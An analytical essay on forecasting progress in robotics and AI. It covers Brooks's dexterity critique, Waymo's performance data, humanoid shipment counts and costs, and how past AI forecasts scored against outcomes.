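Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks most humanoid developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticized companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to teach robots manual skills from video of people at work.

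Speech recognition, image labelling and language models, whose success inspired this work in robotics, all seem to learn from raw data. He argues that in each case engineers first prepared the data in a form suited to human senses or language. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech understandable. There is no such tradition for touch, because people have never had a technology for recording, sending and replaying it.

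Touch also carries a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes a film from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After the researchers numb her fingertips, she drops and fumbles matches and needs about four times as long. A video of her hands would not record the sensations that guided her movements.

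Brooks also argues that developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most train a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a stake in this too, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

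The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from it. Without touch at her fingertips, the woman was slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match, and she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A robot without touch might also manage many tasks slowly. But lack of touch probably can't explain why the models in Arkhangelskiy's test took seven times as long as people, because the people were also working through a robot arm, most likely with little sense of touch.

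Results since Brooks's essay have gone against its strongest claims. π0.7 peels vegetables and makes espresso with only camera images and joint positions as input. Its high-level network, which chooses the next step, also supplies part of the planning that Brooks found missing. Brooks had quoted his colleague Benjie Holson's estimate that robots trained by teleoperation were accurate to about one to three centimetres. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports robots performing contact tasks that need accuracy below a millimetre, without new sensors, and up to six times the performance of the strongest competing method. According to Playground, there was no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading system's odds rose 21-fold in the next three months.

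π0.7 learned its movements largely from teleoperated robots, so this evidence does not settle the argument about video. Brooks also expected robots to master particular tasks and fail to generalise beyond them. The washing machine and dishwasher results fit that expectation, although those models had only a few practice runs and no demonstrations. A fair test would train a robot mainly on video of people, then try it on a wide range of unfamiliar manual tasks in homes it had never seen.

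### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was easier to make computers play board games or do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move like a small child. The usual explanation for this paradox is that animals evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so both feel effortless to people even though they require a lot of computation. A second explanation is the data gap, since people have written down a lot of reasoning but hardly anything about how to hold a cup.

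Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines how GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required difficult reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precision tasks such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. Astra ranked first because enough of the tasks tested knowledge, and a couple more precision tasks might have changed the order.

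But the paradox no longer applies to all physical skills. Moravec counted mobility among the hard problems, yet a drone now flies faster than human champions, and nine language models steered a humanoid through a warehouse without an error. Handling objects is still hard, especially when they are soft, fragile or small. Seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once even after Artificial Analysis told them it was fragile. Playground finds that robot skill is now improving faster than coding. This is compatible with Moravec's observation, because a skill can start far behind and still improve quickly.

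Holson, whose estimate Brooks quoted, had also proposed a "Robot Olympics" of tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months, Physical Intelligence had solved several of these tasks by adapting its latest model to them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He still regards reliability and safety as the main bottleneck, because a robot that succeeds in a video may fail on a different table under different lighting. He points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

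## Robots already at work in factories, homes and on roads

Driverless taxis offer the best evidence of how robots perform in a long-running public service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in March 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week. That was ten times its figure for May 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. By September, the service was open to the public in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

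Those figures come from the company, but Waymo also has to file data with California's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the filing for July to September 2026. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier, but rides per week were only about 8% above April's peak. Over the quarter, 47.9% of its miles had no rider on board. Remote staff helped the cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. That is roughly one stop every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, so by this measure the cars did not become more independent. The count doesn't show how long each stop lasted or how many people Waymo employs to handle them.

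### How safe the taxis are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It estimates the human figure from police reports, with a 32% correction for injuries that drivers never report, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that these areas get almost no snow and that Waymo can't match the human and driverless miles by time of day.

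An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. The study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. California's filing gives a higher overall rate for Waymo, 6.0 collisions per million miles, mainly because the state counts any contact, however minor. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. The institute's president, David Harkey, also warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor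 de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

In November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. A software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people around one car. An average safety record over past miles gives little warning of a fault that appears only in rare situations.

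### Why a 99% success rate is not enough

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a robot completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time, and at 99.99%, about 99% of the time.

The small tests common in laboratories can rarely distinguish a robot that succeeds at a step 99% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. In 20 attempts, the first has an 82% chance of making no mistakes and the second has a 98% chance, so both would probably get a perfect score.

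Recovery from errors changes the result a great deal. If the robot notices and repairs a share r of its failures, its success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p) × r

With p at 99% and r at 90%, the robot has a 99.9% chance of completing each step. It makes as many mistakes as before but finishes 90% of its 100-step jobs instead of 37%. Some mistakes, though, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. If half of the robot's mistakes are like this, r can't exceed 50%, and the robot finishes at most 61% of its jobs. Real mistakes also aren't independent. A robot may fail every time at the same transparent cup, and then trying again won't help.

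A person can step in when a robot gets stuck. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can't recover from failures on its own, a 100-step job needs one intervention on average. If the job lasts an hour and each intervention takes three minutes, one person can look after at most 20 robots, and fewer in practice because some will need help at the same time. At 99.9% per step, the limit is 200. Customers who see only finished jobs might think both robots are equally capable, although one needs ten times as much human help.

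### Humanoid robots in paid work

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoid robots are being shipped. For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000 worldwide (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (WAM, 2026, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*), and Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 (2026, *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, but the body's report did not disclose how it counted them (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

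Shipment counts can also overstate sales. The Chinese company Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold, and customers had not yet accepted some of those shipped. Company targets are even less reliable. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's counts imply that it shipped about 14,300 humanoids in the first nine months. Unless the target includes other products, AgiBot would have to ship at least 25,000 more in the last three months to meet it.

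Most of these robots don't do factory work. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70%. The two sets of figures could be consistent if Smart Analytics Global counts robots that dance at paid events as commercial. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from places such as parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

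Zhou Jian, who heads the Chinese robot maker UBTECH, told 林 (2025), in *21专访｜优必选周剑：相比表演秀，人形机器人更要进工厂干实事*, that customers had wanted robots for carrying, sorting, inspection, assembly and gluing, and that UBTECH had narrowed this list to the first three. He said its robots succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as carrying but were only about 45% as efficient as a human worker, up from 30% at the start of 2025. He hoped for more than 60% in 2026. By these figures, a factory would need at least two robots to replace one worker, and someone would still have to deal with one failure in every hundred attempts.

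### Home robots and the missing count of interventions

*More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Norwegian company 1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month. To judge what such a robot can do on its own, a forecaster would need to know how often a person takes control of it remotely. Nobody seems to publish a figure for home robots comparable to the one Waymo files in California. Without it, a forecaster who sees a robot empty a customer's dishwasher can't tell whether the software or a remote operator did the task.

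UBTECH's first home humanoid, the U1, is a companion, not a housekeeper. It has imitation skin and software meant to recognise emotions, and prices start at 119,800 yuan. UBTECH (2026) announced 13,361 orders on launch day, before the first deliveries, while TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) reported 11,000. Six months earlier, Zhou had said robots would need another five to ten years to reach ordinary households. Orders for a companion are weak evidence that households will get a robot that cleans any sooner than that.

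### Industrial robots

Factories have a much larger stock of conventional robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, but the stock rose by only about 410,000, so around 190,000 of the new robots, nearly a third, must have replaced old ones.

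China installed 354,000 of the new robots. Its electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries took 72% of them, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). These industries have a lot of repetitive work, and engineers can arrange the workplace around the machine. An arm that repeats one weld for ten years counts the same as a robot that can learn new jobs, so the totals measure automation, not generality. The federation forecasts growth of about 7% a year, from 655,000 installations in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which does not include a sudden jump in demand.

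### What limits production and use

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) attributes the high price of humanoids to parts such as force sensors, dexterous hands and actuators, the devices that move the joints. It also lists poor energy efficiency, short battery life and safety as barriers to use in homes, and notes that other kinds of robot often do repetitive work better. Xinhua's *China's UBTECH expands overseas reach with Airbus robot deal* (2026) reports that UBTECH's factory humanoid can change its own battery. That lets it keep working, but the factory has to buy spare batteries and chargers.

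Factory space does not currently seem to be the main constraint. By the end of 2025, UBTECH could build more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year, but it sold 1,079 that year. If robots became much more useful, demand could soon exceed what makers of gears, motors and hands can supply. AgiBot told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a prototype, setting up supply chains and quality control, and maintaining robots for years are separate challenges. Certification also takes time. UBTECH was still leading work on China's national technical standard for humanoids in December 2025, and Waymo needed California's approval to expand to Sacramento and San Diego.

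Whether a customer buys a robot depends largely on what its work costs. The cost of doing what a person does in an hour is

(H + M + W / k) / s

where H is the purchase cost per hour of use, M is maintenance and power, W is a supervisor's hourly wage, k is the number of robots per supervisor, and s is the robot's speed relative to a person's. Bank of America puts the parts for a Chinese humanoid at $35,000 in 2025, falling below $17,000 by 2030. Suppose a robot sells for $35,000 and lasts 12,000 hours, maintenance and power cost $1 an hour, and a supervisor on $25 an hour looks after five robots. At 45% of human speed, the work costs about $20.

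Cutting the purchase price to $17,000 lowers this to about $16, and raising the speed to 60% lowers it to $15. Assigning one supervisor to 20 robots lowers it to $11. The lifetime, maintenance cost and wage are illustrative, but the comparison shows why reliability can matter more to a customer than cheaper hardware.

### Three billion humanoids, or one billion much sooner

Bank of America projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, with 62% of them in homes. Elon Musk expects about a billion by 2036, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*. The growth these require depends on today's stock. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* supplies the figure for 2025, and the company counted over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, with about 16,000,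 the total is 70,000 at the end of 2026, ignoring breakdowns and the few robots from earlier years. Since the counts for 2026 differ by about a factor of two, the calculation is worth repeating with 140,000:

annual growth = (target / stock)^(1 / years) − 1

| Projection | Growth a year from 70,000 | Growth a year from 140,000 | Doubling time from 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: 1 billion by the end of 2036 | 160% | 143% | about 9 months |
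| Bank of America: 3 billion by the end of 2060 | 37% | 34% | about 2.2 years |

Musk's rate of 160% a year is not unusual for a very young industry. Counterpoint expects shipments in 2026 to be 210% higher than in 2025. But robot numbers would have to grow at Musk's rate every year for ten years, and Waymo's growth shows how soon such a pace can slow. Makers would have to add about 615 million robots in 2036 alone, two-fifths as many as there are cars in the world today. Musk also has a stake in the forecast, since Tesla plans to sell humanoids. Tesla was among several companies that shipped between 150 and 500 each in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Robots that build robots could speed up production, but they would first have to be good at factory work.

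Bank of America bases its case largely on ageing populations and a shortage of workers. A shortage of carers creates demand for care robots, but it doesn't show that engineers will be able to build them. Replacing old robots would also become a huge industry. If each robot lasted ten years, maintaining a stock of 3 billion would take 300 million new robots a year.

The bank's projections for the early years look high. It projected 90,000 shipments in 2026, while Counterpoint's counts suggest about 54,000. For 2030 it projects 1.2 million, but IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 and Smart Analytics Global half a million. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 in China alone, excluding prototypes and robots that makers use themselves.

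Sales in 2030 will nevertheless be weak evidence of whether the 2060 projection is right. If shipments follow the bank's path, the stock will be about 2.4 million at the end of 2030 and must then grow 27% a year to reach 3 billion by 2060. If shipments reach only half a million, the stock will be about 1.1 million and must grow only slightly faster, at 30% a year. Musk's projection is easier to test, because the stock would have to triple every year for six years from 1.1 million to meet it.

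### Signs of a general-purpose robot

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a machine can do one difficult physical job among the public, with some remote help. But its cars only drive, so expanding to another ten cities would mostly add evidence about driving. The small number of humanoids in factories is only weak evidence that general-purpose robots are far off, because firms take time to adopt machines that already work. A new AI model could also make existing robots more useful within weeks, if their hands and batteries were good enough. The amount of useful work robots do could then grow much faster than the number shipped.

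Forecasters would learn more from how long it takes to teach a robot a new job. AgiBot's first workstation in one factory took about four months to go live, and copies of it took one to two weeks. The copies show that the company can repeat a solution. If the first installation for an unfamiliar job also took a week, that would be much better evidence of generality, especially if the robot then worked for days without remote help.

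Demand can be tested earlier against Counterpoint's forecast for 2027, in which logistics, manufacturing and the car industry take 72% of the year's humanoid installations. Manufacturing and warehousing took 18% in the first half of 2026. If the share stays near 18%, humanoid sales could still double, but they would mainly reflect demand for shows, guided tours and research.

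## How earlier forecasts turned out

The most common measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident mistake scores 1, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the answers of 421 people to a survey about AI progress in 2025. Three questions asked whether OpenAI's models would move up a level on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for acting autonomously. All three levels rose, so the squared errors were 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from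 answering 50% each time. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. Over a longer list, a good score requires both calibration and resolution, the two components that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes. Suppose two of ten possible events happen. A forecaster who gave all ten events a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.16, but has no resolution, because the forecasts don't separate the two events that happened from the other eight. A forecaster who gave 90% to those two and 10% to the rest averages 0.01.

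### Why nobody can score a date for general AI yet

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament organisers pick questions that are specific, have a deadline and leave no doubt about the answer. General AI has no agreed test, and by most definitions it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even if general AI arrived, that single event couldn't show whether a forecaster's 30% predictions come true 30% of the time.

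Analysts could score the early part of a forecast, but such interim scores favour late dates, whether or not those dates are right. In February 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving before October 2026. The question was still open when that month came, which gives the crowd a Brier score of 0.06. Someone who had said 0% would have scored a perfect 0, and could repeat this every year until general AI arrived.

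So far, little evidence supports choosing long-range forecasters by their record on nearer questions, as LEAP does with its superforecasters. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. In the survey on 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about how much progress towards general AI those scores represent.

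Superforecasters have also shown their skill mainly in forecasts made months ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but forecasts for 2050 look much further ahead.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong about AI

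The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
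|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these forecasts are treated as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% throughout. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that even in 2025, prediction markets gave less than a 20% chance of an Olympiad gold by the end of the year, though on slightly stricter criteria. Still, the four errors were not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all four results, and anyone who didn't foresee it was bound to underestimate them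 all.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. For forecasts two or three years ahead, this is a reason to start from a trend like METR's and depart from it only with good evidence.

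### Recent forecasts that were too slow

LEAP's panelists had already seen more than two years of chatbots when the project began in 2025, but several of their early forecasts were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

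That result is based on only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. A reader commented under the institute's post that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. By that count, AI systems as a group had gone from three problems to five, a smaller advance than the leading score suggests. The forecast was still too low, because the institute will resolve the question at 33% or more.

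In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. (Naam's figure for the same model was four hours.) That model's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was at least five times its 80% horizon. If the ratio is also about five for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is a working week, then AI is already close to completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected that in 2030. This is a rough estimate, since METR changed its tasks between the two models.

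In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company heads were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. These findings support Todd's own argument from March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he says his forecasts were also too slow.

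Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points rather than odds. When a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4%, the odds of solving a problem roughly double. The same doubling from 10% gives about 18%, not the 12% reached by adding two points. Someone who adds a fixed number of points each year will therefore forecast too little progress through the middle of the range.

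People who followed AI more closely made more accurate forecasts. The 421 respondents to the survey of forecasts for 2025 had mostly found it through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for tests of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and too high for a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). The underestimates in other forecasts thus came partly from whom the organisers asked.

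### An unsolved problem in mathematics

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one on the Millennium Prize list, in about 2054. Todd himself gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. In late October, Todd still described it as lacking formal validation, so it is safer not to count the forecast as resolved.

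A second result has stronger support. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. On 25 November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* cautioned that someone still had to confirm that the file stated the real problem, and said no outsider had reported doing so. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations of Lean specialists certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November, after two independent tools matched the statement to the standard one.

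Whether this counts as AI solving the problem depends on how the forecast question was worded. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand. This seems to fit LEAP's version, which required only that AI "substantially assist" and which the median expert had given a 60% chance of happening by 2040. The 2054 date looks far too late on either reading.

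### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and surpass people within a few years. Todd reports that the group later estimated events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event set 30 months after publication would take 33 to 43 months. The scenario showed the future its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts, so they should have expected reality to run somewhat behind it. But they graded themselves, and had to choose which events to count and how to calculate a speed from them. One easily checked number was higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

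In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* judges this false, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of the code people generated and 20–25% of the code that went into production. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website, lists the prediction in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) as one of four misses among five settled forecasts. Another miss was Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct forecast was the Olympiad gold. This record doesn't contradict Todd's finding, because the site collects the most widely publicized predictions, and moderate dates rarely get attention.

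Another failed forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton's forecast was about reading scans, but his advice assumed that this was most of the job. Radiologists also examine patients, carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so software could match them on many scans without replacing them.

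Carmakers' dates for driverless cars were too early as well. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in large-scale ride-hailing service by 2021, and Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened, and Waymo's whole fleet had fewer than 4,500 cars in November 2026. Forecasts for humanoid robots have begun to prove too optimistic too. Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would probably build several thousand that year, but it shipped at most about 500.

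### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and the scorecards on the same blog, he concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, he predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He marked this correct in mid-2026, ahead of that date, because nobody had shown a robot that could reliably do even one of these tasks.

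Most of his predictions give a year before which something won't happen, so only an early arrival can prove them wrong. He wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and they were below 8.5% in 2025. He was right, but he would also be right if the share took until 2060 to reach 30%. His predictions that something will happen by a given year are a harder test. He expected more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, and both companies offering them have paused their flights.

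Brooks also decides whether his own predictions have come true. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's service already looks much like that. Brooks objects that customer agents, remote staff who send the cars instructions, and gig workers who shut doors left open help run it, so Waymo hasn't delivered the cars that companies once promised. His point about the technology is fair, but an outside grader might have marked his prediction wrong.

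### Whether physical work is different

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate software and overestimate machines that work in the physical world. The best evidence comes from groups that forecast both. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected laundry-folding machines by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 thought they had yet to arrive. The 2016 group also expected AI to take 43 years to be able to do mathematical research, which now looks much too long.

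Participants in the 2022 tournament made similar errors about hydrogen and carbon capture. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual 0.01 million.

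The sample is small, and there are exceptions on both sides. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when Brooks made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growth he calls very surprising. Amodei predicted faster progress in code than occurred, even though code is software. The forecasters also differ. Much of the record on software comes from panels and surveys, while the dates for driverless cars and humanoids come mostly from companies that sell them and so have a reason to promise early delivery.

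The difference may also be between forecasts of ability and forecasts of use. Benchmarks measure ability, while putting a million robotaxis on the road, reaching a target price for hydrogen or having AI write 90% of all code also depends on factories, customers and habits. Many forecasts of physical technology are about use, so the few resolved cases aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The laundry question is an exception because it was only about ability, and machines still took longer than forecast.

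### Older forecasts of AI and other technologies

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The most common ones placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts contradicted each other, and their dates were much like those given by non-experts and those in earlier predictions that had failed. A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to check soon.

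The current dates don't quite follow this pattern. In AI Impacts' four surveys, the date for even odds of HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, then 37, 24 and, in December 2024, 18 years away. If researchers were merely repeating a comfortable number of years, that number should have stayed about the same. But the last figure falls within the old 15-to-25-year range, so the next few surveys will be a better test.

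Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, which gives no general rule for moving a date for general AI in either direction. Quantitative methods predicted when something would happen better than expert opinion did, and accuracy fell as the time span grew. Forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

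Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, was more doubtful that much could be learned from past forecasts. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. Most were too vague to judge, and few included probabilities. There was also usually no simple baseline to compare them with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious. The 2022 tournament avoids all three problems, but its first results cover less than three years. More of its questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

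### Correct about the economy, wrong about the machines

Forecasts of AI's consequences have fared differently from forecasts of its abilities. Todd reports that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. Respondents to the survey on 2025 expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

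Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than forecast. The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Because $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of American GDP, revenue could beat these forecasts without much visible effect on the economy as a whole.

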